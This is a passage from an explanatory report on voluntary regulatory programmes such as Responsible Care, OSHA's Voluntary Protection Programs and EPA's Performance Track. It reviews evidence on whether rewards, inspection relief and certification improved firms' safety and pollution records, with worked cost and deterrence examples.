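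Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to deal with selection into the programme. One set of instruments came from the characteristics of a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join the programme, but should not directly change pollution at the owner's plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9%. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, had found no reduction in pollution per employee on average, and increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution in some analyses. The size of any increase is therefore uncertain, but neither paper found that the programme reduced members' pollution.

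### Why accidents and pollution gave different answers

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. They counted those that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, while non-members had 1.12. But after adjusting for selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

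They attribute the contrast to how much each kind of improvement was worth to the firm. Preventing accidents can lower a firm's liability and insurance costs, and managers can often do it by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals. This is another example of the multitask problem, since firms had promised to do both but put their effort into the one that saved them money.

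Differences in reporting may also explain part of the contrast, if members estimated their toxic releases more carefully than other firms did. A death or three hospital admissions is much harder to overlook than a toxic release.

But the accident estimate is uncertain. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate of non-members. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and matching members with similar non-members gives a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. The programme may have prevented accidents early on, before other firms caught up, or it may never have had much effect.

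The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. If a lack of checks had been the main problem, members should then have improved faster than non-members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though serious accidents are so rare that the study could easily have missed a small effect.

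The pollution result suggests that outside checks are not enough if they check the wrong thing. Responsible Care's certifiers examined management practices, so a company could pass without polluting less. This may also be why ISO 14001 could improve legal compliance when Responsible Care did not reduce pollution. A management system can remind staff of duties the firm already has, such as permit conditions and filing deadlines, but it gives the firm little reason to take on expensive new ones.

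### Two schemes that paid cash

Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given employers a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance if they set up a certified safety committee. The state's guidance requires every committee member to be trained to find hazards and investigate accidents. The committee must meet monthly, keep minutes and normally have at least as many worker representatives as management representatives.

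Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, compared participating firms with matched non-participants, using insurance claims and audits of the committees. Firms with higher injury rates were more likely to join, so the program attracted firms with room to improve. But participants' injury rates fell no more than non-participants'.

The likely reason is that many firms took the discount without doing the work. Injuries fell at firms that trained their committee members as required, but so many others ignored this and other requirements that the researchers detected no overall effect. In the 2008 version of their study, Liu and colleagues concluded that carrying out the programme properly probably prevents injuries. That may be right, but managers who arranged the training were probably also more serious about safety in other ways, which could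 explain the fall in injuries.

The discount also went mostly to large employers. In 2007 it cost $32.2 million and went to 4,716 of 234,664 eligible policies, according to PCRB's *Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program Offset*, an exhibit from the state's insurance rating bureau. Those 2% of policies accounted for about 20% of the premiums, as one would expect, because a percentage discount is worth more to employers with larger premiums. It was worth about $6,800 to the average participant that year, but would have been worth about $560 to the average non-participant, which would hardly cover a year of monthly meetings.

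To cover the cost of the discounts, the bureau recommended adding 1.06% to the expected claims costs on which insurers base their premiums. Small firms outside the scheme therefore help pay for large participants' discounts. In its *PA Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026), the bureau acknowledged that participants may be getting more credit than its data strictly justify, but added that many other factors affect what employers pay.

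A Canadian scheme rewards a whole management system rather than a committee. Firms that pass a safety audit, many of them in construction, receive a Certificate of Recognition and can get a rebate on their workers' compensation premiums. In 2018, the Partnership for Work, Health and Safety, a research group at the University of British Columbia, evaluated whether certified firms in Alberta had lower injury rates and whether this varied by industry and period. It also separately analyzed certified firms alone, using their audit scores from 2006 to 2015.

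Any agency that rewards procedures could test its audits by comparing injuries at firms with high audit scores to injuries at similar firms that barely passed. If the high-scoring firms have no fewer injuries, the auditors are probably scoring paperwork. The comparison takes little extra work for an agency that already holds audit and injury records, and it avoids some of the selection problem because every firm in it chose to join.

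### When each basis is defensible

Rewarding results is defensible when the harm is frequent and someone other than the firm can check the count. The count must also cover most of the harm the agency wants to prevent, or firms will neglect the rest. Injuries at a large warehouse could meet these conditions, since the agency can compare the firm's figures with hospital records and insurance claims.

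Small firms are much harder to reward for results, because luck affects their injury rates so much. The agency would need to average their rates over several years. Counting only serious injuries makes the figure harder to fake but increases the effect of luck. A plant that averages two injuries a year, with one in 20 serious, will have a serious injury about once in ten years.

For explosions and other rare disasters, the agency has to rely mainly on procedures. It should reward specific, observable actions known to reduce the risk, rather than the existence of a management system. The findings from California and Pennsylvania suggest checks an inspector can make, such as asking workers what their last safety training covered, or choosing a hazard from a committee's minutes and going to see whether anyone has fixed it.

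An agency can also base the reward on procedures alone and respond to a rise in injuries by visiting the plant rather than withdrawing the reward. Managers would then have less to gain from hiding injuries. OSHA requires a low injury rate as well as good procedures, so managers still have a reason to underreport, because a plant with excellent procedures can lose its place in the program over a few reported injuries.

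When an agency can neither count the harm nor observe the precautions that matter most, it should not attach a large reward to something else just because it can measure it. A small reward, such as public recognition, will draw less effort away from the precautions the agency cannot observe.

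## Choosing the reward and working out its cost

A reward's value to a firm can be very different from the expense or harm it causes the public. A certificate costs the agency almost nothing and may win the firm customers, whereas cancelling an inspection may save the firm a day's disruption and leave a dangerous machine unguarded.

| Reward | Worth to the firm | What the public gives up | Can the agency withdraw it? |
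|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Most to firms whose customers, neighbours or recruits care about safety | Little money, but people may trust a firm that doesn't deserve it | Yes, though it must admit a mistake in public |
| Cash | Its face value | The money, including what goes to firms that change nothing | Future payments easily, past ones with difficulty |
| Inspection relief | The disruption and fines that an inspection would have brought | The injuries that an inspection would have prevented | Yes, by sending an inspector |
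| Penalty relief | The reduction in the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it | Revenue and some deterrence | For future cases, but rarely for settled ones |
| Safe harbour | The expected cost of the claims it blocks | Victims' compensation and some of the firm's reason to be careful | Usually only through a new law |

Firms can also gain in ways the agency doesn't control. Delmas and Terlaak point out in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* that a firm can use an agreement with a regulator to develop environmental skills before its competitors do.

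Penalty relief is worth little where fines are small or rare. Suppose a violation carries a fine of 100, a firm has a 10% chance of being fined, and the agency halves the fine for firms with a good compliance programme. The relief is worth 5 to the firm. If the agency doubles the fine to 200 and still halves it for firms with a good programme, the relief is worth 10, and those firms face the same fine of 100 that everyone faced before. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) favour setting high penalties and reducing them for firms that do compliance work.

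Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, similarly propose raising the fines for firms that did not look for their own violations. Looking is risky because it creates evidence that a regulator can use. The Coors Brewing Company discovered that beer spilled at its Colorado brewery was causing illegal emissions, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise. The higher fines would be difficult to apply, because a regulator can seldom tell how thoroughly a firm has looked.

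A safe harbour can be worth far more than any of these, because it may cover very large claims. If a firm has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $500 million in damages, full protection is worth $5 million a year to the firm. The public gives up that much in expected compensation, and may give up some safety too. An unprotected firm would pay $2 million a year for a precaution that halves the risk, because the precaution cuts its expected damages by $2.5 million. A protected firm would save nothing by taking the same precaution unless the safe harbour's conditions included it.

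### Which firms take the reward

Suppose an agency offers a reward worth 10 to any firm that meets a safety standard. A firm that already meets the standard has no extra cost, so it takes the reward and changes nothing. A firm that could meet it for 6 improves and comes out 4 ahead, while one that would have to spend 15 stays out. The cost of the scheme therefore depends on how many firms of each kind there are, as in these two invented industries of 100 firms:

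| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with no extra cost | 60 | 10 |
| Firms with a cost between 0 and 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Firms with a cost above 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total reward paid | 800 | 700 |
| Reward paid per firm that improves | 40 | about 12 |

If each improvement prevents harm worth 25, the agency gets good value in industry B but pays 40 to prevent that harm in industry A.

A larger reward makes this worse in industry A. Say the agency doubles it to 20, and ten of the firms that had stayed out join and improve. The agency pays 1,800 instead of 800, because it also pays twice as much to the 80 firms that would have joined anyway. It spends an extra 1,000 to get ten more improvements, so each one costs 100.

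Cash is therefore a poor reward in an industry where many firms already meet the standard, but other rewards may suit such an industry. Sending 60 extra certificates costs almost nothing. Inspection relief may even work best for these firms, since inspectors would have found little wrong with them.

The example keeps the standard fixed while the reward rises. Real schemes with larger rewards usually require more of their members and can end up with fewer of them, as Performance Track did compared with 33/50.

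### When faking pays

Some firms will claim the reward without doing the work. Let R be the reward and g the cost of faking, such as paying someone to write up safety checks that never happened. The agency catches a faker with probability p, takes back the reward and imposes a penalty F. On average, the faker gains

(1 − p)R − pF − g

This is zero or less, so that faking doesn't pay, when

p ≥ (R − g) / (R + F)

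With g = 1, the agency needs at least these chances of catching a faker:

| | No penalty beyond losing the reward | F = 5 | F = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10 | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| R = 100 | 99% | 94% | 55% |

If an agency makes its reward ten times larger but keeps a weak penalty, it has to catch nearly every faker. With a reward of 100, it would need a penalty of about 890 to keep the required chance of catching a faker at 10%. A scheme that can only expel its members should therefore offer a small reward or check members very thoroughly.

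A lifetime ban mainly deters firms that could profit from joining honestly, because they have future rewards to lose. A firm with a cost of 15 could never profit from joining honestly, so being caught and banned leaves it where it would have been if it had never joined.

Another problem with inspection relief is that it lowers the chance of detection. If the agency's only check on members is a review every four years, it catches at most about a quarter of fakers in any year. With R = 10 and g = 1, it would then need a penalty of at least 26.

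Heavy penalties also keep out some honest firms, because agencies make mistakes. If the agency wrongly judges 2% of honest members to be faking, a penalty of 80 plus the lost reward costs an honest firm 1.8 on average. Firms that would have to spend between 8.2 and 10 to meet the standard will then stay out. The formula also assumes that managers care only about money. *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on environmental enforcement, cites studies in which explicit threats reduced compliance, and evidence that financial incentives can displace people's own wish to obey the law.

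### The price of a missed inspection

To work out what the public loses from inspection relief, an agency needs to know how many injuries an inspection prevents. This is hard to measure, because inspectors often visit after an accident, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway. But between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect.

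In a study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used those inspections to compare 409 inspected firms with 409 others in the same industries and regions. Levine described the study to Congress at a hearing on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*). They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' safety logs, because inspectors often make firms record injuries more fully, which can look like a rise in injuries.

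Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and compensation costs by 26%, and the benefit appeared to last at least five years. Levine estimated that one inspection was worth very roughly $230,000 over five years, including medical costs and lost earnings. That estimate is based on the 26% fall in costs, and would be about $85,000 if based on the 9.4% fall in injuries.

The comparison in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* was less random than the title suggests. Cal/OSHA picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to find similar firms for the comparison themselves. A Department of Labor review with the same title rated the causal evidence as moderate for this reason, though it noted that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

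The study also raises doubts about what inspection relief is worth to firms. It found no sign that inspections harmed sales, employment or survival, although the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%. Levine calculated that an inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000, which would make inspection relief a bad bargain for the average firm in the study. Managers may want it anyway, because they can see a fine but not the injuries an inspection prevents. Firms that are already safe would also lose less by skipping an inspection.

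A later study, Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), used inspections that were assigned at random. OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme listed workplaces with high injury rates, and where a local office couldn't inspect them all, software randomly chose which ones it would. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They valued this at about $125,000, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024).

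The analysis the researchers had committed to in advance gave a weaker result. Each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries, a 4% reduction that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research. This figure is probably too low because it doesn't account for the 24% of comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected in the following three years. Even so, preventing 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000 at the researchers' estimate of $53,529 per serious injury, while an inspection cost OSHA only about $3,400.

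### Moving inspectors to riskier sites

Inspection relief can still reduce injuries overall if the inspectors go to more dangerous sites instead. Suppose OSHA cancels 100 inspections at member sites that each have 0.6 serious injuries a year. If each inspection would have cut a site's injuries by 9% for five years, the cancellations lead to 27 more injuries. Suppose also that reviewing the members takes as much staff time as 60 inspections, which leaves 40 for dangerous sites. If each of those prevents 2.4 injuries, they prevent 96 in total, for a net reduction of 69. The agency would break even with about 11 inspections left over.

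OSHA has had plenty of dangerous sites to send inspectors to. In the states it covers directly, it never assigned an inspection for 39% of the entries on its highest-priority lists from 2001 to 2010, according to figures from Johnson and colleagues. But exempting members of the Voluntary Protection Programs from inspection may free very few inspectors. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. At a rate of 1%, exempting all 2,174 sites that were members in 2008 would have avoided about 22 inspections a year. The true number could be higher, since many members are large industrial plants, but their low injury rates would have kept most of them off the priority lists.

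Better targeting of inspections could achieve much more. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years, instead of using a single year's injury rate. Machine-learning predictions raised this only to 2.1 or 2.2 times. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they estimated that better targeting could reduce the number of injured workers by up to 16,000 over a decade without increasing the inspection budget. An agency could get most of this benefit by using the simple four-year rule, without exempting anyone.

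But past injury figures are an imperfect guide. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, and misses dangerous firms that report inaccurately or have been lucky. OSHA now allows for this. Its *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) directive makes an injury rate markedly below the industry average one of the grounds for inspection, according to Carrier Management (2025). OSHA had earlier put some workplaces with very low rates on its inspection lists to check whether their figures were reliable. So an unusually low injury rate can prompt an inspection at a plant outside the Voluntary Protection Programs, while it helps a plant applying to the programs win exemption from routine inspections.

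### Lighter enforcement for firms with good records

The calculations so far count only what inspectors prevent by visiting, and leave out the care that firms take because they expect a visit.

The economist Winston Harrington modelled this in 1988. In his model, a regulator inspects one group of firms rarely and fines them lightly, and inspects another group often and fines them heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules in the lightly inspected group moves to the strict one, and a firm found complying in the strict group has a chance of moving back. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these numbers, among others:

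| | Lightly inspected group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |

If compliance costs 200 a period, it costs more than the expected fine in either group. Yet a firm in the strict group should comply if a clean inspection gives it a 90% chance of moving back to the other group, where it can expect to pay much less. Once there, it should break the rules until it is caught. A firm that follows this strategy complies about 31% of the time, and the regulator inspects it in about 29% of periods. If the regulator instead inspected every firm at that rate, even with the heavy fine, the expected fine would be about 88 and the firm would never comply.

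Record-based enforcement gets more compliance from the same number of inspections, but the firms with good records are the ones cheating. Firms would comply in both groups only if their compliance costs were below 10, the expected fine in the lightly inspected group. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that the approach has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, because a firm that always complies is not deterred by the threat of being moved to the strict group. To keep members honest, an agency must make the inspections and fines they still face cost them more than they could save by cheating.

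The model assumes that firms know their group and its inspection rate, minimise their long-run costs, and cannot fool an inspector. It also assumes a limit on fines, since otherwise the regulator could raise them. Cason and Gangadharan put 114 students in the firms' position. With the numbers above, the students complied 11% of the time in the lightly inspected group and 63% in the strict one. The difference was in the direction the model predicts, but behaviour was less sharply divided.

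Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of Canadian petroleum storage sites in which inspections slightly deterred later violations. Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above and just below OSHA's cutoffs for its inspection lists. Being just above a cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 30 percentage points. But among workplaces that OSHA did not inspect, those just above had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below.

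That is weak evidence that OSHA could exempt firms without making them careless. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed each year, so managers could hardly have responded. Members of a reward scheme could respond, because they know they are exempt.

### The threat of a law

Firms may also do voluntary work to avoid a compulsory rule. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter that negotiate while a law is possible. As an invented example, suppose a law would cost a firm 20 and has a 10% chance of passing if there is no agreement. The firm expects to lose 2, so it will volunteer to do work that costs up to 2. If the chance is 80%, it will volunteer to do work that costs up to 16.

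In the model, a single firm can always find a deal that benefits both sides, because voluntary action can be more flexible than the law and cheaper to administer. But the firm generally makes more effort when the law is more likely to pass. The result depends on the assumption that an agreement prevents the law, and on the firm believing that the law could pass without one.

When many firms are involved, each can hope the others will do enough to prevent legislation. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms would still take part if the government threatened the whole industry with a pollution tax unless it met a joint target. A firm has reason to stay in the agreement if leaving would trigger the tax, but firms outside it also avoid the tax without helping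 to meet the target. A reward that only members receive can partly offset that advantage.

But such schemes may be most common where the threat of a law is weakest. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that programmes based on publicity and modest technical help may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. If so, an agency can't count on fear of a law to make up for a small reward. A legislature could restore the threat by passing the compulsory rule in advance, to take effect automatically if the industry misses its target.

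## Deciding which firms to admit

An agency can reward the right firms only if it can tell them from the rest. EPA tried to do this for nine years with Performance Track, which it promoted as a programme for "top environmental performers". It could check whether a plant met the entry conditions, but it never established whether the plants it admitted were better than their competitors. Most of the evidence comes from Coglianese and Nash, who studied the programme with some funding from EPA.

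### What EPA asked for and what it offered

EPA modelled the programme on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs and on StarTrack, a pilot in New England whose members had to hire an outsider every third year to certify their audits. EPA had written to 1,300 potential members of StarTrack, but by 1999 only 15 plants belonged. It wanted a simpler process for the national programme. To join Performance Track, a plant needed:

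- an environmental management system, which until 2004 it could audit itself
- a clean record, with no criminal conviction for an environmental offence in the past five years and no significant civil violation in the past three
- two past environmental improvements, and promises of at least four more that went beyond the law (plants with fewer than 50 workers needed half as many)
- a way of informing its neighbours about its environmental impact and responding to their concerns.

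The application form was 29 pages long, with more than 50 pages of instructions, but EPA never defined how big a promised improvement had to be, except that it should be "significant". Managers chose their own goals, mostly from a list of categories such as water use and air emissions. Members then reported their progress every year and reapplied every three years.

In return, members got a flag to fly outside the plant, a listing on EPA's website and meetings with senior officials. EPA gave them low priority for routine inspections, let them file some air pollution reports less often, and let them store hazardous waste for two or three times the usual period.

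This relief was worth very little. In 2004 EPA estimated that it would save members a total of about $700,000 over three years. Coglianese and Nash calculated the savings as about $1,350 a year per member, but dividing EPA's total among the roughly 300 members at the time gives about $780. In a 2006 survey, members ranked regulatory relief last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

The relief probably saved EPA's inspectors little work either. About half of the members held no major environmental permit, and by the end 37 of them were post offices. Inspectors would seldom have visited such sites anyway. Running the programme took about 18 staff at headquarters and the equivalent of 15 more in regional offices, or roughly one employee for every 16 members.

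### How EPA screened applicants

EPA admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants, or 75%. A contractor checked each application for errors and gaps, and EPA searched its enforcement databases and consulted the Justice Department about violations. If an application fell short, officials often coached the plant through several rounds of corrections. Among the applicants EPA kept out, the most common recorded reason was a compliance problem (31%), and EPA recorded no reason for another 35%.

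An agency that admits three-quarters of its applicants can have an elite membership only if most of the applicants are elite. If a fifth of the applicants are top performers and the agency admits all of them, they will still make up only 27% of the members (20 out of every 75).

EPA could not tell what share of its applicants were top performers, because it collected performance data only from plants that applied. A plant could show that it had cut its water use by 10%, but nobody checked whether similar plants had cut theirs by 20%.

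EPA also admitted plants without visiting them, and its paper review missed problems that were visible on site. When it visited 24 members in 2003, it found substandard management systems at 15. If those 24 were typical, between 40% and 80% of members had substandard systems, but EPA may have chosen plants it already had doubts about. EPA asked plants with poor systems to withdraw, and from 2004 it required applicants to have their systems independently assessed. Coglianese and Nash report that such problems then became less common.

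### Whether members polluted less

The Toxics Release Inventory, the public record used to study 33/50, also covers plants that never applied to Performance Track. Researchers later used it to check EPA's choice of members, which EPA had made without it.

Fei Yu, working with Coglianese, compared the applicants that EPA admitted with those that it rejected or that withdrew. The admitted plants released about 850,000 fewer pounds a year in one statistical model and about 3 million fewer in two others. The data ran from 1988 to 2002, mostly before the programme existed, so they describe the kind of plant EPA chose and not the effect of membership. The analysis used up to 3,022 yearly records from only about 200 plants.

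Counting pounds released gives a mildly harmful chemical the same weight as a very toxic one. An EPA model estimates the health risk from each chemical using its toxicity, how it spreads and how many people it reaches. When Yu weighted releases by this risk, the difference between admitted and other applicants was no longer statistically significant.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, working for Coglianese and Nash, compared 129 members with all the plants that report to the inventory. If members had been typical, a quarter of them would have fallen in each row of this table:

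| Position among all reporting plants | Members, by pounds released | Members, by estimated health risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 21% | 20% |
| Second quarter | 15% | 16% |
| Third quarter | 22% | 36% |
| Highest quarter | 43% | 29% |

Coglianese and Nash conclude that members posed a slightly higher risk to public health than the average reporting plant. They present this as a result of weighting by risk, but 64% of members were in the worse half whether releases were weighted by risk or counted in pounds alone. The choice of comparison group matters more than the weighting. EPA picked its lower-polluting applicants, but even those released more than most plants in the country.

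That does not mean they were badly run, because the ranking does not adjust for a plant's size or industry, and members were probably larger than average. In a survey of four industries, the median applicant had 450 workers, compared with 252 at the median plant that had never applied.

EPA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, compared a random sample of members with the averages for their industries. It found that 22 of 27 had lower toxic releases than average, and EPA said this confirmed that members led their peers. But a few very large polluters can raise an average so much that nearly every plant falls below it. If nine plants release 1 tonne each and a tenth releases 91, the average is 10 tonnes and nine of the ten plants are below it. The auditors also found that 13 of 35 members had a worse compliance record than their industry's average.

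None of these comparisons can show whether members were among the best in their industries. EPA could have made a better one by ranking each plant against others in its industry on releases per unit of output, averaged over several years. An agency could then invite the top plants instead of waiting for applications, and so reach good plants that would never have applied. Ranking works only where every firm has to report comparable figures, and most of Performance Track's members did not report to the inventory.

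### Who joined

Coglianese and Nash, with Jennifer Howard-Grenville, also asked what made members different. They chose five members at random from one region and paired each with a plant that had never applied but was similar in industry, size, compliance record and surrounding community. All ten plants had some form of environmental management system, and toxic releases had fallen at nine of them.

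The researchers interviewed the environmental manager at each plant. Managers at member plants said their bosses strongly supported joining, and several called it an easy decision because they already did most of what EPA required. They described membership as a kind of advertising, and expected regulators they knew well to be more understanding about a minor violation. Managers at the other plants saw little point in looking green to outsiders when they had a business to run. One said, "You just can't do everything." These managers mostly wanted EPA to set clear rules.

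A larger survey supported the same conclusion. Of the 678 plants that replied, 153 had applied to the programme. On a five-point scale, applicants rated the importance of government recognition at 3.8, compared with 3.0 at plants that had never applied. Applicants also sought the opinions of community and environmental groups more often, and 75% took part in some other voluntary programme, compared with 31%. But the two groups rated the importance of exemption from inspections almost identically.

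It isn't surprising that applicants did more community outreach, since EPA made it a condition of entry. Applicants' desire for recognition is more informative, because EPA didn't require it. The survey may understate the difference, since only about a fifth of the randomly chosen plants that received it replied, and plants that avoid attention were presumably the least likely to reply.

The evidence that members performed no better environmentally than other plants is weaker. The case studies could hardly have found a difference in compliance, because the researchers had matched the plants on it. In the survey, applicants reported going beyond the law in an average of 4.7 out of nine areas, compared with 3.4 for other plants. These are managers' own accounts, and managers at plants that seek publicity may describe their plants generously. So Performance Track's members may have been somewhat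 better than average. Coglianese and Nash established that nobody could show the members were the best, and that a liking for recognition distinguished them more clearly than anything in their environmental record.

The survey also casts doubt on EPA's hope that other plants would improve in order to join. Among respondents outside the programme, 52% had never heard of it and another 26% knew only a little about it.

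### Whether members kept their promises

The Inspector General's auditors also checked whether 30 members had met the goals they set themselves for a three-year period. Only two members had met all their goals. EPA replied that many of the goals were "stretch goals", which it had never expected plants to achieve in full, and that the plants had met more than half of their commitments overall.

The two figures are compatible. If each plant sets four goals and has an even chance of meeting each one, only one plant in 16 will meet all four, or about two in 30. The auditors' finding therefore makes the members look worse than they were. But EPA's reply doesn't show that they did well, because a plant that sets easy goals will meet more of them. An agency that judges members by the share of goals they meet will encourage them to promise less.

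The goals were mostly conventional. About 86% of the 1,228 commitments in one of EPA's annual reports concerned waste, energy, air emissions, water or materials. Apart from air emissions, these are areas where a plant can often save money by using or discarding less. EPA credited the programme with cutting water use by 2.87 billion gallons, among other gains, but never compared this reduction with what other plants achieved over the same years. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) concluded that the programme lacked clear plans linking its activities to its goals, and lacked measures that would show whether it was working.

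A RAND study that EPA commissioned shortly before the programme closed was more favourable. *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (Hassell, Clancy and colleagues, 2010) describes the programme as having had "mixed success". It recommends that EPA keep looking for approaches that complement regulation, keep trying to change corporate culture, have outsiders evaluate the key parts of its programmes, and find new ways to validate firms' environmental performance independently.

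RAND also criticised the lack of tiers. EPA had planned a second, more demanding tier of membership, but officials couldn't decide what to require for it. Some also worried that a higher tier would imply that existing members were not at the top. With only one tier, a plant received all the benefits as soon as it was admitted, however well or badly it performed.

Members may have benefited from better relations with regulators, which pollution figures don't measure. In a 2004 survey, they gave a friendly working relationship with EPA and state agencies as their main reason for joining and staying. But Borck, Coglianese and Nash point out in *Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs* that such effects are hard to measure. For example, complaints from neighbours could fall because they trust the plant more, or rise because they have started talking to it. An evaluator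 would also need the same information from plants outside the programme, which have less reason to provide it.

By then the programme had lost its political support. Environmental groups had accused EPA of rewarding polluters, and national news outlets had covered the story. In December 2008 Lisa Jackson, who was about to become head of EPA, called it "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". She announced its closure the following March, and it formally ended on 14 May 2009.

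### Why richer rewards can mean fewer members

Performance Track's managers constantly tried to recruit more members, often by proposing better benefits. Coglianese and Nash argue that this approach was bound to disappoint, because the EPA programmes with the most generous rewards had the fewest members. They call this pattern the participation paradox.

Their explanation is that agencies attach stricter entry terms to richer rewards. Officials who exempt a firm from a rule will face criticism if the firm turns out not to deserve it. When EPA proposed larger benefits for Performance Track in 2005, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the entry terms did not ensure that members deserved them. EPA added only modest benefits, such as letting members apply to inspect some hazardous-waste tanks monthly instead of daily or weekly. In his 2015 review of the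 study in Jotwell, Eric Biber adds that politics is not the only reason for strict terms, since relief given without a substantial contribution in return would amount to weakening the law.

If an agency raises both the reward and the entry requirements, firms may drop out because the extra cost exceeds the extra reward. Suppose a firm spends 6 to earn a reward worth 10, and so gains 4. If the agency raises the reward to 15 but the new requirements cost 14 to meet, the firm gains only 1. A firm that would have to spend more than 15 will drop out.

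Three of EPA's programmes fit this account:

| Programme | What a participant had to do | Main reward | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Send a short letter | A certificate | About 1,300 companies |
| Performance Track | Complete a 29-page application and meet four conditions | Recognition and minor relief | About 550 sites |
| Project XL | Negotiate an agreement with EPA and community groups | Exemption from almost any rule | About 50 sites |

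In 1995, EPA launched Project XL, which offered a plant its own rules if the plant could show that they would produce better environmental results. The computer-chip maker Intel needed 100 meetings of four to six hours each to reach its agreement. EPA then had to publish a special regulation for each site and invite public comment on it.

Coglianese and Nash also scored 29 EPA partnership programmes from one to three on the strictness of their entry terms and on the size of their benefits. Stricter programmes generally offered more and had fewer members. At one extreme, about 13,000 participants had filled in a form to receive information from SunWise, a sun-protection programme for schools. At the other, Sustainable Futures had eight members. It offered chemical companies faster regulatory treatment of new products, but required days of training and a change in how they developed those products.

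Coglianese and Nash estimated that about ten times as many US sites were certified under ISO 14001, the private environmental standard, as belonged to Performance Track. The two had similar requirements, but only Performance Track offered regulatory relief. That relief was worth perhaps $1,000 a year, and may have mattered less to firms than a certificate that customers around the world recognise.

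### How strong the evidence for the paradox is

Three programmes are weak evidence that strictness affects membership. They can be ranked in six ways, so there would be a one in six chance of the order in the table even if strictness had no effect. The programmes also count members differently, since a single member of 33/50 could be a company with dozens of plants.

The set of 29 programmes is larger but not very varied. More than half had middling entry terms and middling benefits, and only a handful offered any regulatory relief. The two extreme cases drew on populations of very different sizes. The United States has far more schools than companies developing new chemicals, so SunWise would probably have had more members than Sustainable Futures even if both had asked for the same amount of work. Coglianese and Nash acknowledge that their scores are imprecise and that they could not allow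 for the number of eligible firms or how hard EPA recruited.

Comparing membership levels within a single state programme avoids some of these problems, because the same agency runs every level. In 2011 North Carolina's easiest level had 97 members, and its two harder levels had little more than a dozen each. Wisconsin's easiest level had 82 and its hardest had six. This is better evidence that demanding terms keep firms out, but higher levels are meant to be harder to reach, so they would usually have fewer members whatever the reward.

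OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs are a possible counterexample. They combine a demanding review with exemption from routine inspections, yet they had 2,339 members in 2013, including those in state versions. Coglianese and Nash reply that the federal scheme had only 71 sites after nine years, far fewer than Performance Track had when it closed at about the same age. Their point holds for the early years, but membership doubled between 2003 and 2008, after OSHA gave each regional office a target for new approvals. A scheme with strict terms and a substantial reward can therefore grow if the agency recruits hard enough, though an agency under pressure to recruit may become less selective.

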